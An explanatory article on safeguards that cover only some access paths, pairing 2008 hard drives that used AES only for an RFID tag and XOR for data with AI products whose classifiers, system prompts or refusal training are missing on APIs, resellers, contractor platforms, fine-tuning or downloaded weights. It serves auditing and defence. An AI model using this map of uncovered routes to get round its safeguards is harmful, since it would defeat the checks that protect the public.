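# Safety layers that guard only some access paths: the hard drives that used XOR behind AES, and how to audit AI products for the same fault

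## What encryption and AI safety layers are meant to protect

Storage encryption scrambles the data on a device so that a thief cannot read it. An AI safety layer is any protection, such as a request filter or an account check, that a company puts around an AI model to keep people from using it for serious harm. The two technologies work differently, but both can fail when strong protection covers only part of a system. In 2008, reviewers found that some hard drives sold as AES-encrypted used AES, a strong public cipher, only on the ID of the electronic tag that unlocked them, and scrambled the data with a much weaker operation called XOR. Similarly, some AI products have had a strong filter on one route to a model and no filter on another.

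### Encryption at rest

Data "at rest" is data stored on a disk rather than travelling over a network. *Guide to Storage Encryption Technologies for End User Devices* (Scarfone, Souppaya and Sexton, 2007), written for the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), explains how to protect this data and the limits of that protection. Full disk encryption protects everything it has encrypted while the computer is switched off. Once the owner has started the computer and signed in, it gives no protection, and the operating system has to keep intruders out by other means.

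They recommend the AES cipher wherever possible because it is strong and fast. AES became a US standard in 2001, and NIST (2023) revised the standard without changing the algorithm. AES encrypts 16 bytes at a time, and with a 128-bit key it puts each block through ten rounds. Nasr and Carlini explain these rounds for readers who are not cryptographers in *Cryptanalysis of 7-Round AES via the Algebraic Structure of its S-box*. Each round replaces every byte using a fixed table, moves the bytes around, blends them in groups of four (except in the last round) and mixes in key material with XOR. The table is essential because the other steps are all linear, and anyone with some matching pairs of original and encrypted text could undo a cipher made only of those steps by solving linear equations. The table makes the cipher nonlinear, and the repeated rounds spread its effect across the whole block.

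After nearly thirty years of attempts, the best single-key attack on full AES is only about four times faster than trying every key, and still takes about 2^126 trials. In July 2026, Anthropic's AI model Claude Mythos Preview found a faster attack on a version of AES cut down to seven rounds, reducing the work from 2^99 encryptions to roughly 2^90. *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (Anthropic, 2026) reports that the finding affects no system in use. *LLMs won't break symmetric crypto* (Aumasson, 2026) also sees no threat to AES, and suggests that the model's failure to find anything stronger is perhaps more significant. If a drive really does encrypt its data with AES under a secret key, a thief has no practical way to break the cipher and has to look for a mistake elsewhere.

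XOR is far simpler. It compares two bits and outputs 1 if they differ and 0 if they match. XOR the byte 01100001 (the letter "a") with the key byte 10110100 and the result is 11010101; XOR that with the same key byte and the letter comes back. With P for the original data, K for the key and C for the scrambled version:

P ⊕ K = C  C ⊕ K = P  P ⊕ C = K

The third equation means that anyone who knows or can guess part of the original data can work out the key for that part. This doesn't help them if the key is random, as long as the data, and never reused, because they still can't work out the rest of the key (such a scheme is unbreakable). But if a device uses the same fixed block of key over and over, correctly guessing one block of data is enough to decrypt everything. Disks contain a lot of guessable data. For example, empty regions often contain only zeros, and XORing the key with zeros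 leaves it unchanged, so anyone who reads the encrypted data in those regions can read the key.

### Unlocking a device and encrypting its contents

Authentication and encryption are easy to confuse, and a product label that mentions AES does not show which of them AES is used for. *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems*, a 1975 tutorial by the computer scientists Saltzer and Schroeder, distinguishes the two. Authentication verifies the identity of whoever makes a request. Encryption, which the tutorial calls encipherment, scrambles data under a secret key so that the data is safe even without physical protection. A password prompt in front of an unencrypted disk provides only authentication, so a thief can move the disk to another machine and read it there.

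In most products, a chain of keys connects the two. Scarfone and colleagues explain that a user's key often decrypts another key, which then decrypts the data. Apple's *Intro to FileVault* describes a current example, disk encryption on Mac computers. A recent Mac encrypts the disk's contents with AES using a data encryption key, encrypts that key with a second key, and protects the second key with the user's password combined with an identifier inside the chip. The owner can therefore change the password without re-encrypting the whole disk.

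With FileVault switched off, the Mac still encrypts its internal disk with the same cipher, but only the chip's identifier protects the key, so the machine can decrypt its data without anyone's password. Switching FileVault on limits who can get the machine to do this. The 2008 drives had the opposite fault, because they used AES to control unlocking but only XOR to encrypt the data.

### What surrounds the model in an AI product

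A language model is a very large file of numbers, called weights, that a computer uses to turn one text into another. Before release, the maker usually gives it refusal training, which uses examples to train the model until it tends to decline harmful requests. That tendency is stored in the weights, so every copy of the weights has it. But people keep finding ways of asking, called jailbreaks, that get an answer anyway, so companies also put protections around the model as separate software.

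When someone types a question into a chat app, the service first checks their account and may turn away a banned user or restrict a new one. The app then places the system prompt, a set of standing instructions, ahead of the question, and the model receives the two together. The system prompt steers the model but cannot force it to comply. An input classifier, a separate and usually smaller model, reads the request and can block it before the main model writes anything. If the request gets through, the main model starts to answer, and its refusal training takes effect at this point. An output classifier checks the answer as it appears and can cut it off partway. The order varies somewhat between products.

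Last, the service logs the exchange so that reviewers or slower software can go through it afterwards. Anthropic's safeguards plan for its models pairs real-time blocking classifiers with more powerful offline ones that look for jailbreaks. Anthropic also lists access controls and a bug bounty, which pays outsiders for reporting weaknesses. Offline review can lead to a closed account or a better filter, but it cannot take back an answer the user has already read.

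Classifiers cost money and sometimes block innocent users, and much of the engineering goes into reducing both problems. The system in *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) used one classifier for the input and another for the output. It raised refusals by 0.38 percentage points in a sample of 5,000 real conversations and increased the computation needed to run the model by 23.7%. The output classifier checked the answer without the question, so it could miss harmful answers that look harmless on their own.

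*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) addresses this with an exchange classifier, which assesses the request alone, then checks the answer in small batches alongside the request. To reduce computation, the system screens in two stages. A lightweight first stage checks every exchange and passes suspicious ones to a second stage that uses more compute. Because a first-stage flag doesn't cause a refusal by itself, that stage can tolerate more false alarms. In the final version, the first stage is a probe, a small calculation on the main model's internal signals, and the whole system flagged only 0.05% of real traffic. A probe needs access to the model's internals, so only whoever runs the model can run it.

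### The routes to one model

Everything above applies to a person typing into the maker's own app. The same weights usually serve several other access paths, meaning routes by which a person or program can get output from the model or change it. The right-hand column below lists the protections a request can miss on each path, though companies set these paths up differently and a particular company may have closed any of these gaps.

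| Access path | What a request can pass through | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Consumer app | Account check, the maker's system prompt, classifiers, refusal training, logging | Usually the least of any path, though features inside one app can differ |
| Developer interface (API), through which other software sends requests | A check on the developer's account, classifiers, refusal training, logging | The maker's system prompt; any check on the end user, whom the maker may not know |
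| Cloud reseller, a company that sells access to another firm's model | The reseller's own account check and logging, refusal training | The maker's account checks and logs; classifiers, unless they also run on the reseller's service |
| Tools and agents, where the model searches, runs code or operates other software | Whatever protections the app or interface underneath applies | Checks on text that comes from a tool and not from the user; checks on actions as distinct from words |
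| Contractor and staff platforms | Staff sign-in, refusal training if the model has already had it | Classifiers, the consumer system prompt, monitoring designed for customers |
| Fine-tuning, the further training of a finished model on new examples | Account check, screening of the examples | Some of the refusal training, which the new examples can weaken |
| Downloaded weights | Refusal training, until someone trains it out | Everything that runs on the maker's servers |

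The system prompt is the layer whose absence from some access paths is easiest to see. Claude's web, desktop and mobile apps put one at the start of every conversation, but according to Anthropic's *System prompts*, updates to it do not apply to the developer interface. That is reasonable in itself, since a developer building a tax assistant needs different instructions from a general chat app. It becomes a safety problem if the maker puts a safety rule only in the system prompt.

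Companies leave some gaps on purpose. Anthropic's generally released models ship with real-time classifiers against prohibited cyber activity, but its *Improving our alignment and security efforts* explains that certain users can reach models whose output the classifiers do not restrict. Outside evaluators of cyber skills and some early-access partners work with reduced safeguards. Testers have a good reason for this access, because they cannot find out what a model is able to do if a filter stops it first. A deliberate exemption for known users differs from a gap that nobody has noticed. Anthropic evidently regards accidents as possible too, since it was also building controls to stop its own employees from accidentally running agents with weaker protections. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that the company's biological-weapons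 classifiers did not run on contractors' chats from May 2025 to April 2026.

### Coverage and strength

A protection's coverage is the set of access paths on which it runs. Its strength is how well it resists misuse on those paths.

A garden pool might have a two-metre steel fence on three sides and a flower bed on the fourth. The fence is strong but its coverage is poor, since a toddler can walk through the flower bed and fall in. Raising the steel to three metres would not make the toddler any safer, because the fourth side would still be open. A waist-high picket fence all the way round the pool would have complete coverage and would stop a toddler, though any ten-year-old could climb it.

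Averaging protection across routes is misleading because someone who can choose will take the weakest route open to them. Which routes are open depends on the person. Getting onto a contractor platform takes a job or a stolen login, whereas anyone can download published weights. A filter missing from published weights therefore exposes the model to far more people than the same filter missing from a contractor platform.

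Storage encryption can also leave some copies of the data unprotected, even when the cipher is sound. Scarfone and colleagues describe a common setup in which the user keeps sensitive documents in an encrypted container, a single file that holds other files. The container doesn't protect anything outside it, including the swap and hibernation files, where the operating system may have saved readable copies of the same documents.

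Published tests of AI classifiers mostly measure how well the classifiers resist attack. Cunningham and colleagues had people try to get their systems to answer eight questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. The attackers found 13 high-risk weaknesses in 695,000 queries to the older design and 2 in 226,000 queries to the exchange classifier. The second rate is about half the first, though it is based on only two weaknesses. In more than 1,700 hours of attacks on the final system, no one found a method that got fully detailed answers to all eight questions. These are good results, but every query went to a system with the classifiers switched on, so the tests could not reveal a path on which they were off.

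Saltzer and Schroeder's 1975 principle of complete mediation requires a system to check every access to every protected object, whatever route the request takes. They intended it to apply during start-up, recovery, shutdown and maintenance as well as in ordinary use. Computer security has methods for checking whether a safeguard meets this requirement.

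## The 2008 hard drives that used AES for the tag and XOR for the data

In February 2008 the German technology publisher heise and its computer magazine c't took apart an external hard drive case that its seller advertised as AES-encrypted. They read the disk directly, bypassing the case's electronics, and found that almost anyone could have unscrambled the data. In December heise found the same weakness in a second German product built around the same chip. In both products, AES protected only the ID of the tag that unlocked the drive.

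### The Easy Nova Data Box

The first product was the Easy Nova Data Box PRO-25UE RFID, a case for a 2.5-inch disk from the German vendor Drecom. *USB drive manufacturer encrypts data with XOR* (Paulo, 2008), a post to a cryptography mailing list, quotes heise's account of the specifications, which listed hardware data encryption with 128-bit AES and a disk of 160 or 250 gigabytes. The owner unlocked the drive by swiping an RFID tag along the case. The tag was a chip small enough for a key ring, and a reader in the case identified it by radio. A controller chip, the IM7206 from the Chinese manufacturer Innmax, then made the disk appear on the computer as an ordinary USB drive.

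The controller sits between the USB socket and the disk, so everything the computer reads or writes passes through it. That makes it a sensible place to encrypt, and the computer needs no special software. The Data Box worked with Windows, Mac OS X and Linux. One commenter under juct's *Cracking a Crypto Hard Drive Case* (2008), a post on the technology forum Slashdot, liked the idea because it would give him secure storage on a locked-down computer where he couldn't install anything.

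The disk was a standard part that anyone could remove and read with other equipment, so the data was safe only if it was well encrypted on the disk. Well-encrypted data looks random, even where the original is repetitive. According to the blog post *All that encrypts hard drives may not be crypto* (2008), c't found very little randomness on the Data Box's disk and immediately saw a repeating pattern. heise described "almost identical columns of numbers" and concluded that the controller was XORing the same 512-byte block with every sector. A sector is the fixed-size piece in which a disk stores data, here also 512 bytes long. A 250-gigabyte disk has nearly 500 million sectors, and anyone who worked out the block once could read all of them.

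The word "almost" in heise's description matters because repetition alone would not have ruled out AES. In the crudest use of AES, each 16-byte block is encrypted separately under the same key, so identical blocks produce identical output. But changing one letter in a block scrambles AES's output for the whole block, whereas with XOR it changes only that letter's byte. Long rows of stored numbers that match except for a byte here and there therefore point to XOR.

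When heise confronted Innmax, the company explained that the chip used AES only when saving the tag's ID in the controller's flash memory, which keeps its contents when the power is off. For the data it used a proprietary algorithm, meaning one of its own that it did not publish. *Proprietary encryption strikes again* (2008), a security blog's comment on the affair, quotes Innmax's further claim that the chip offered only basic protection and was for "general purpose" users. (*All that encrypts hard drives may not be crypto* credits the explanation about the tag to Easy Nova, but the heise text that Slashdot readers quoted credits Innmax.)

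### The "key" that AES protected

People retelling the story often shortened it. One Slashdot commenter wrote that the chip maker had implied AES for all the data when the chip used it only for "the key". Readers could easily take this to mean the data encryption key, which well-designed systems such as Apple's FileVault do encrypt. By Innmax's account, though, AES encrypted an ID number that the controller kept to recognise the owner's tag, not a data encryption key.

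Hiding the ID has some value. A commenter on *The Doghouse*, a blog post by the cryptographer Bruce Schneier (2008), guessed that Innmax wanted to keep people from reading the tag's ID off the drive. Someone who knew the ID might be able to duplicate the tag and unlock the case. But hiding the ID doesn't stop a thief who takes the disk out of the case, because that thief doesn't need a tag.

Germany's Federal Office for Information Security (BSI) notes that an ordinary hard drive password may likewise have no encryption behind it, but still considers it basic protection against theft. The Data Box offered slightly more protection, since a thief who connected its disk to another computer would at first see scrambled data.

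Even if Innmax had used AES to encrypt the controller's copy of the 512-byte block, the data would have been no safer, because a thief could still work out the block from the disk. Generating the block with AES wouldn't have helped either. Leichter (2008), in *AES HDD encryption was XOR*, joked on the same mailing list that the block was highly secure because "Triple AES" had generated it.

### Why a reused XOR block fails

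A toy disk with four-byte blocks shows the problem. Each byte in the table is shown as two hexadecimal (base-16) digits, which run from 0 to 9 and then A to F. The secret block is 5A C3 17 E8, and the disk holds a word, some empty space and another word.

| Contents | Original bytes | Secret block | Stored bytes |
|---|---|---|---|
| EGGS | 45 47 47 53 | 5A C3 17 E8 | 1F 84 50 BB |
| Empty space | 00 00 00 00 | 5A C3 17 E8 | 5A C3 17 E8 |
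| FIGS | 46 49 47 53 | 5A C3 17 E8 | 1C 8A 50 BB |

In the middle row, where the original bytes are all zeros, the stored bytes are the secret block. Anyone who guesses that this part of the disk was empty can XOR those four bytes with each of the other two rows and read both words. For instance, the first byte of the first row gives 1F ⊕ 5A = 45, the code for the letter E. Cryptographers call this a known-plaintext attack, because the attacker starts from some original text they know or can guess.

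The two words also give something away before anyone has guessed anything. Both end in GS, and both stored rows end in 50 BB. On a real disk, similar pieces of data leave similar rows of numbers, as heise saw. XORing the two stored rows with each other removes the secret block altogether. With P₁ and P₂ for the two words and K for the block:

(P₁ ⊕ K) ⊕ (P₂ ⊕ K) = P₁ ⊕ P₂

Here the result is 03 0E 00 00, which is the difference between EGGS and FIGS and doesn't depend on the key. Four letters are too few to work back from, but with longer texts a patient analyst can often recover both originals because ordinary language is predictable.

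The drives' real block was 512 bytes, or 4,096 bits, which is 32 times the length of a 128-bit AES key. Nobody could find a random block of that size by trying every possibility, but breaking the encryption didn't require that. Leichter objected when heise's December report called 128 bits a "short" key length, because no conceivable attempt could try every key of that length. He worried that the belief that longer keys must be better helps sell bad ciphers with thousands of key bits.

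Several Slashdot commenters pointed out that many of the best encryption methods depend on XOR, so XOR itself is not the weakness. The toy disk would have kept both words secret if it had used a fresh random block for each row. Stream ciphers achieve much the same effect by stretching a short key into a long run of random-looking bytes and XORing those with the data. AES can do this too, in counter mode. The device encrypts a number with AES, XORs the result with a block of data, and uses a new number for the next block.

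One Slashdot commenter suggested that the makers of the Data Box might have used AES in counter mode but failed to change the numbers from one sector to the next. AES would then have produced one constant block that was XORed onto every sector, which is exactly what heise saw. The "AES data encryption" label would have been true in a narrow sense, but the data would have been just as easy to read. Innmax's explanation rules this out for the IM7206. Still, a buyer who knows that a drive uses AES on the data also needs to know how the drive uses it.

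### The Digittrade Security hard disk

By December 2008 another German vendor, Digittrade, had launched the Digittrade Security hard disk with the same IM7206 controller. The blog post *Another 'Encrypted' Drive Vendor Outed* (2008) reproduces heise's report. Digittrade advertised strong 128-bit AES encryption on the packaging and its web page, but heise again found that each sector was XORed with the same 512-byte block. Accessing the data took less than ten minutes, and unscrewing the case took longer than breaking the encryption.

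heise already knew this controller from its February test, so the ten minutes do not show how long someone would need who was starting from nothing. Still, heise judged that the method needed no deep knowledge of cryptography, and its February findings were public. A thief with some technical skill could have started from the same place.

Drecom had said that Innmax misled it, but Digittrade told heise that it did not advertise AES data encryption at all, and that it pointed out to customers that the data had "an additional, different method" of protection. Yet the box was labelled "All the information is encrypted with 128-Bit AES". A buyer would naturally take "all the information" to include the files on the disk, and heise thought the phrase left no room for doubt. The reply also makes it hard to see Digittrade as a victim of the chip maker, because it shows that by the time the company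 answered heise, at the latest, it knew that AES did not protect the data.

Digittrade was more careful in its later documents. The *Protection system* section of the user manual for a later model, the RS256, describes access control and data encryption under separate headings, with 128-bit AES for the RFID access and 256-bit AES for the stored data. By July 2010 the company was also promoting drives that needed both a smartcard and an eight-digit PIN. Invest in Saxony-Anhalt's *Data safe for the highest safety standards* (2010) quotes Digittrade's managing director, Manuela Gimbut, on the new generation of drives and reports that they encrypt all data to the AES standard.

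According to the data sheet for an even later model, Digittrade's *HS256 S3*, the drive encrypts every sector and every byte, is BSI-certified, and uses AES in a method for disks called XTS. XTS XORs each block with a value that depends on its position on the disk, both before and after AES, so identical blocks in different places come out different. The data sheet's claims are the company's own, as were those on the 2008 box, but a buyer can learn from them what AES encrypts, and a tester could check them.

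### Other products with the same chip

heise found that Innmax's chip was in a number of other products, and *All that encrypts hard drives may not be crypto* put the figure at another half-dozen or so models. One product with the IM7206 was the AMMO, a sturdy metal case from the Taiwanese company In Win. TechPowerUp's *In Win AMMO 2.5 inch RFID Enclosure Review* praises its construction and tells readers that the chip uses 128-bit AES to protect the contents of the drive. The reviewer then advises against keeping state secrets on it, on the grounds that 128-bit AES was no longer unbreakable. The advice was sound for the wrong reason. AES was and is secure, but Innmax had admitted that this chip did not use AES on the data. The AMMO presumably had the same weakness as the two German drives, though this inference rests on its chip and not on a test of the AMMO itself.

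Not every RFID drive used the Innmax chip. Raidsonic, a rival, advertised in its press release *ICY BOX with immobilizer* that AES in its 26-euro case protected the disk, "not only the identity of the RFID token". That was the right claim to make, but shoppers had no easy way to check it. Other sellers were less clear about what AES protected. Gizmodo was wary of a Freecom drive whose specifications described the RFID keycards as AES-encrypted. Taken literally, that phrase covers only the cards, so buyers had to guess how the drive stored its data.

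According to juct, the manufacturer announced in February 2008 that it was reworking Drecom's drive and would reintroduce it later that year. One commenter on Schneier's blog mentioned a corrected chip, the IN8202, but it is unclear whether that chip ever reached customers. Digittrade launched its drive with the old chip, the IM7206, even after heise had exposed it. In December heise noted that Innmax was still advertising the IM7206 with AES encryption, without explaining what the AES encrypted.

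### The argument over blame

Easy Nova's product manager, Holger Henke, told heise that the label "128-bit AES Hardware Data Encryption" was improper, and blamed Innmax's misleading specifications. The security researcher Peter Gutmann agreed in *USB drive manufacturer encrypts data with XOR* (Gutmann, 2008), a reply to Paulo's post. He put the fault "squarely with Innmax" and cleared Easy Nova and the other vendors that used the chip. Innmax wrote in its specifications that the chip used AES encryption, without mentioning that this applied only to the RFID part. Gutmann allowed that Innmax could defend the wording on a technicality, since it had never promised to encrypt all the data on the disk, but nobody reading the specification would understand it that way. By the same reasoning, he added, Innmax could have stored the data with no encryption at all.

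Matthew Skala, commenting on Schneier's blog, was less willing to excuse the vendor, Drecom. He thought Drecom was probably right that the specification had misled it, but he had not seen the document and noted that Drecom had a motive to exaggerate. He argued that Drecom had some responsibility to examine the chip's output, as heise had done, before mass-producing a product around it, and that its apparent failure to notice the problem was negligent whatever Innmax had written.

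Skala's argument is stronger. Gutmann is right about where the confusion began, but the vendors then strengthened the claim. By Gutmann's account, Innmax wrote in the specifications only that the chip used AES encryption. Drecom promised AES "data encryption" on its label, and Digittrade promised on its box to encrypt "all the information". heise's tests suggest that Drecom hadn't checked its claim, and that Digittrade either hadn't checked or had printed the claim anyway. A commenter under juct's post noted that the buyer's contract is with the company that sold the case, so that company owes the refund whether or not it can recover the money from its supplier.

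Another Slashdot commenter defended the product. He argued that weak scrambling is enough to stop the casual snooping that such a case is meant to prevent, because most thieves want to sell a stolen drive and would have no idea how to decode it. Innmax's remark about "general purpose" users suggests a similar view, which may well be true of most thefts. But a vendor who holds that view can print "basic protection" on the box. Someone who sees "128-bit AES" may reasonably decide to carry medical records or company accounts on the drive, and would lose far more if a thief did decode it.

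In his March newsletter, Schneier (2008) wrote that such cases are why security products are hard to evaluate, because "the devil is in the details". A year later, after another maker's encrypted drive turned out to be weak, Schneier (2009) wrote in *The Doghouse* that he didn't buy hardware-encrypted drives because buyers have to trust the vendor, and he didn't.

A vendor can test a product's encryption instead of taking it on trust. One commenter under juct's post recommended encrypting known data and comparing the output with that of an AES program already known to be good, which does not require understanding the product's inner workings. *Analysis of an encrypted HDD*, a 2015 conference paper on a different drive, lists the simpler step of checking that the stored data looks encrypted among its basic tests. Either test would have exposed the IM7206's flaw before Drecom labelled its drives.

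Commenters on Slashdot also pointed out two limits of such tests. One said that heise could examine the Data Box only because its controller and disk were separate parts. If a maker had built the same XOR scheme into the disk or a USB stick, its weakness might have gone unnoticed. Another replied that the Data Box failed in an unusually crude way because its chip did not even apply the advertised algorithm to the data. More often, he argued, a product encrypts correctly but is insecure for another reason, such as reusing a key or writing it to the disk, and its output can still look good.

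## Later encrypted drives that failed outside the cipher

Three later groups of products encrypted data with AES, but a thief could still get in through faults in the steps between the owner's password and the readable data. These faults are harder to spot than the one in the 2008 drives because the stored data looks as random as it should.

### The USB sticks of 2010

In *Kryptografisch sicher?* ("Cryptographically secure?"), the German security company SySS announced that it had cracked a SanDisk USB stick with hardware encryption and a US government certificate. SySS reported the flaw in December 2009, and within weeks SanDisk, Kingston and Verbatim had published warnings about their secure sticks. Dark Reading's *Secure USB Flaw Exposed* lists four SanDisk models and three from Kingston. SanDisk counted 16 affected product versions, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Cracked USB drives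 show NIST certification is not so secure*.

The stick's hardware encrypted the data with 256-bit AES, and Route Fifty's *FIPS-certified USB drives have security flaws* notes that AES itself remained secure. To read the data, the owner plugged the stick into a Windows computer and typed a password into a login program. If the password was right, the program sent the stick a string of characters that authorised decryption.

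SySS found that this string never changed, according to an account by The H, heise's English-language news site, quoted in Schneier (2010), *FIPS 140-2 Level 2 Certified USB Memory Stick Cracked*. After performing various cryptographic operations, the program sent the same string to every stick of this type, whatever the password. Without the right password, SySS got the string to a stick and could read everything on it.

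One commenter on Schneier's blog described the string as a message that the user knows the password, so the drive may unlock itself. He added that any mention of encryption after that point was meaningless. The usual remedy, he wrote, is the chain of keys that Apple's FileVault uses. If the drive needs the password itself to recover the data encryption key, a program can't unlock it just by reporting that the user knows the password.

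MITRE's public catalogue of security flaws lists the two flaws in SanDisk's USB sticks separately. *CVE-2010-0224* (2010) records that the sticks relied on a program on the host computer to check the password. *CVE-2010-0225* (2010) records that a fixed 256-bit key gave access to the readable data.

The three brands had the same fault because they shared a design. Verbatim's *Corporate Secure FIPS Security Policy* (2008) lists the same hardware part number and two of the same firmware versions as SanDisk's certificate. Kingston's controller had the same AES test certificate as SanDisk's, according to a copy of the official list kept by Cryptsoft (2008). As with the Innmax chip, a buyer who switched brands could end up with the same weakness.

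### What the certificates covered

Some of the sticks had a certificate under FIPS 140-2, the standard that the US government requires for encryption products. NIST runs the certification programme with a Canadian agency, and independent laboratories do the testing. Route Fifty lists two SanDisk models and one Verbatim model as certified, and describes other affected models from all three companies as uncertified. (Infosecurity Magazine reported that all the affected drives had certificates.)

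NIST said in January 2010 that, based on its initial analysis, the flaw appeared to be in "the software authorizing decryption, rather than the cryptographic module certified by NIST". It was still investigating whether the certification process should change and had not revoked any certificates.

The answer depends on the evaluation boundary, the line between the parts of a product that were tested and the parts that were not. According to Cryptsoft's copy of the entry, certificate 932 for SanDisk's sticks covers only a controller chip with a small memory chip attached, which the laboratory InfoGard tested in 2008. SanDisk's *S2 FIPS DiskOnKey Controller Security Policy* (2008) draws the boundary around those two chips and the connection between them. The flash memory with the owner's files was outside the boundary, and so was the login program, although SanDisk supplied it on the stick.

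A second laboratory had examined more of the same SanDisk product, covering the stick's whole circuit board but not Windows. The Australasian Information Security Evaluation Program published its *Certification Report* on 28 September 2009, less than three months before SySS reported the flaw. The evaluation was at the second of seven levels of the Common Criteria, an international standard for evaluating security products. According to the report, the stick received the password and compared it with a stored one, which contradicts MITRE's entry.

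The evaluators had little chance to notice. They sent commands to the stick with an older developer toolkit, and because the toolkit was designed for different hardware, they couldn't test the login and logout functions through it. They still concluded that the stick would resist an attacker with "Basic" abilities. The report warns that certification is no guarantee against vulnerabilities. It also advises customers to order sticks in multiples of 20, so that they come in sealed cartons and any tampering in transit would show.

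Bruneau (2010), in *Secure USB Flaw Exposed*, passes on a colleague's view that the fixed value was the encryption key itself, identical in every device because that made manufacturing easier. But the evaluators wrote in the same report that each stick generated its own AES keys. Both could be partly right if one shared key unlocked the sticks and a separate key encrypted each stick's data. The evaluators seem to have been wrong about the password check, though, so their report can't settle the matter.

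NIST's answer was correct about where the password check took place, but it understated the certified chip's role in the fault. The controller was inside the boundary, and it accepted one unchanging string as proof that the right person had logged in. SanDisk's security policy also claims Level 2 for "Roles, Services and Authentication", so a buyer could reasonably expect the certificate to cover logging in. The fault involved parts on both sides of the boundary, and testing either part alone could have missed it, because the login program rejected wrong passwords and the chip refused to decrypt until it received the string. To find the fault, a tester had to check whether anything other than the login program could send the string.

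The H questioned how USB sticks with such a flaw could have earned one of the highest certificates for cryptographic devices. Schneier replied that hardly anyone understands what the certificate means. He wrote that Level 2 means only that the product uses certain good algorithms and has some tamper resistance and tamper evidence. He blamed marketing departments for encouraging customers to treat conformance to a standard as security.

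Verbatim and SanDisk issued software updates for their sticks, and both maintained that the flaw was in the application on the computer, not in the device. But a thief can choose which program to run, so a corrected login program helps only if the stick also stops accepting the old string. Kingston replaced its affected sticks. StorageNewsletter's *Kingston to Replace Affected Secure USB Flash Drives* (2010) reports that the company promised new units with "an improved security architecture". A reader of Bruneau's notice wondered how many customers would send their old sticks back without erasing them.

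Later documents show the boundary more plainly. NIST's *Certificate #1306* (2010), for another Kingston stick, has a caveat that excludes the software supplied with the stick from the validation. SanDisk's *Cruzer Enterprise FIPS Edition Security Policy*, which is newer than the one for certificate 932, also puts the files on the stick's built-in CD partition outside the boundary, but adds that they "cannot lead to a compromise of the module's security". The earlier sticks kept their login program on such a partition, so a careful buyer would want to know who had tested that claim. NIST's *Certificate #932*, the original certificate, now has the status "historical", and the listed reason is a change in the rules for random number generators.

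### Self-encrypting drives and BitLocker

*Self-encrypting deception* (Meijer and van Gastel, 2019) makes it harder to blame such failures across the industry on a single careless engineer. That explanation was possible for the 2010 sticks because they were essentially one design. The two Dutch researchers studied solid-state drives (SSDs), which store data on memory chips, from several large makers. Most of these drives followed public standards, whereas earlier research had found serious faults in individual products that used their own schemes, including a USB stick called the Secustick that unlocked on a command containing no password.

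A self-encrypting drive has its own AES processor and encrypts everything it stores, even before the owner sets a password. The data is then only as safe as the data encryption key. Meijer and van Gastel considered the case where someone gets hold of a switched-off computer, such as during a border search in a back room, and the owner knows they have it and won't enter the password. Sound encryption software keeps the data fully confidential in that situation, and a self-encrypting drive should too.

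They drew up a list of possible flaws and then checked nine models for them by reverse engineering the firmware, the drive's built-in software. They read the code that handled passwords and keys, and on several drives they confirmed their findings by recovering data without the password. They couldn't obtain firmware for one model, the Samsung T5, but showed by experiment that its password played no part in producing the key. Their verdicts were:

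| Drive | Verdict | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| Crucial MX100 and MX200 | Compromised | The password does not protect the data encryption key |
| Crucial MX300 | Compromised | The password protects the key, but the drive also keeps copies that need no secret |
| Samsung T3 and T5 (portable) | Compromised | The password does not protect the data encryption key |
| SanDisk X600 | Probably compromised | The protection holds in only one configuration |
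| Samsung 840 EVO and 850 EVO | Depends | The password protects the key in some modes and not in others |
| Samsung 950 PRO | Probably safe | It has the same weak mode, but few owners are likely to use it |

The three manufacturers together made roughly 60% of the SSDs sold between 2014 and 2018. The paper's abstract describes this as the share of the market affected, but not all of those drives were shown to be flawed. Meijer and van Gastel tested a handful of models, and in some of them the protection worked under the right settings.

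The most serious flaw was that the encryption key did not depend on the password. When someone enters a password on the MX100, the firmware runs it through a one-way function and compares the result with a stored value. If the two match, the drive unlocks. Everything needed to decrypt the data is already on the drive, so someone who gains control of the firmware can make the check accept any password.

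A drive with a proper chain of keys doesn't depend on that answer. With D for the data encryption key:

second key = f(password, salt)  stored value = AES(D) under the second key

The salt is a random number that makes the result differ between drives. A wrong password produces a wrong second key, which turns the stored value into gibberish. An intruder who forced the drive to accept a wrong password would still not have D.

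Crucial revised its cryptographic code for the MX300, which does compute keys from the password. But Meijer and van Gastel traced the drive's setup and found that it also stored copies of an important intermediate key with nothing secret to protect them, which provided a way around the password.

Samsung's 840 EVO and 850 EVO support two security standards. Under the older one, ATA Security, the password protects the key only if the owner chooses the "Maximum" setting rather than "High". Under the newer one, TCG Opal, Meijer and van Gastel found no weakness in how Samsung linked passwords to keys. The portable T3 is essentially an 850 EVO with a USB connector and special firmware, but its password feature behaves like the weak "High" setting, even though Samsung already had a better scheme.

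The 840 EVO could also keep an unprotected copy of its key after an owner set a password for the first time. To wear its memory evenly, an SSD often writes updated data to a new place and leaves the old copy for a while. The researchers found that about one update in twenty left an old copy, and that roughly a week of ordinary office use overwrote it. They considered an attack using such a copy mostly theoretical, and Samsung told them that it had changed the storage method from the 850 EVO onwards.

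The standards help explain why so many drives failed. ATA Security was designed only to control access and doesn't require encryption, so a drive that merely checks the password before granting access complies fully. TCG Opal does require AES, but it gives no guidance on how to connect passwords to keys and has no published reference implementation for makers to copy. It also requires complicated features, such as several passwords that can each open several separately locked areas of the disk.

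Makers could test their drives for compliance, but those tests only check that a drive responds correctly to certain sequences of commands. A tester might check that the drive refuses a wrong password and opens with the right one. A drive with no link between password and key passes just as one with a proper chain of keys does, because both respond the same way. Meijer and van Gastel thought the complexity, the lack of guidance and these limited tests were together the likely root cause of several of the weaknesses.

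Microsoft's disk encryption software, BitLocker, exposed people who had never chosen hardware encryption to these flaws. If a drive advertised that it could encrypt, BitLocker by default used the drive's encryption instead of its own. TechRadar's *Microsoft will now encrypt new SSDs with BitLocker* explains that Microsoft did this to help performance. Someone who turned on BitLocker with an MX100 got the MX100's flaw, probably without knowing that the drive was doing the encryption. People whose SSDs had no encryption feature were better protected, because BitLocker encrypted their data itself. By the time of the study, the performance argument was weak, since ordinary processors had gained built-in instructions that made AES fast in software.

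Meijer and van Gastel told Microsoft, Crucial and Samsung about the flaws in early 2018 and made them public that November. The CERT Coordination Center's *Self-encrypting hard drives do not adequately protect data* (2018) collects the companies' responses. Samsung offered new firmware for its portable drives and recommended separate encryption software for its other drives. Western Digital, which owns SanDisk, later released a firmware update for the X600.

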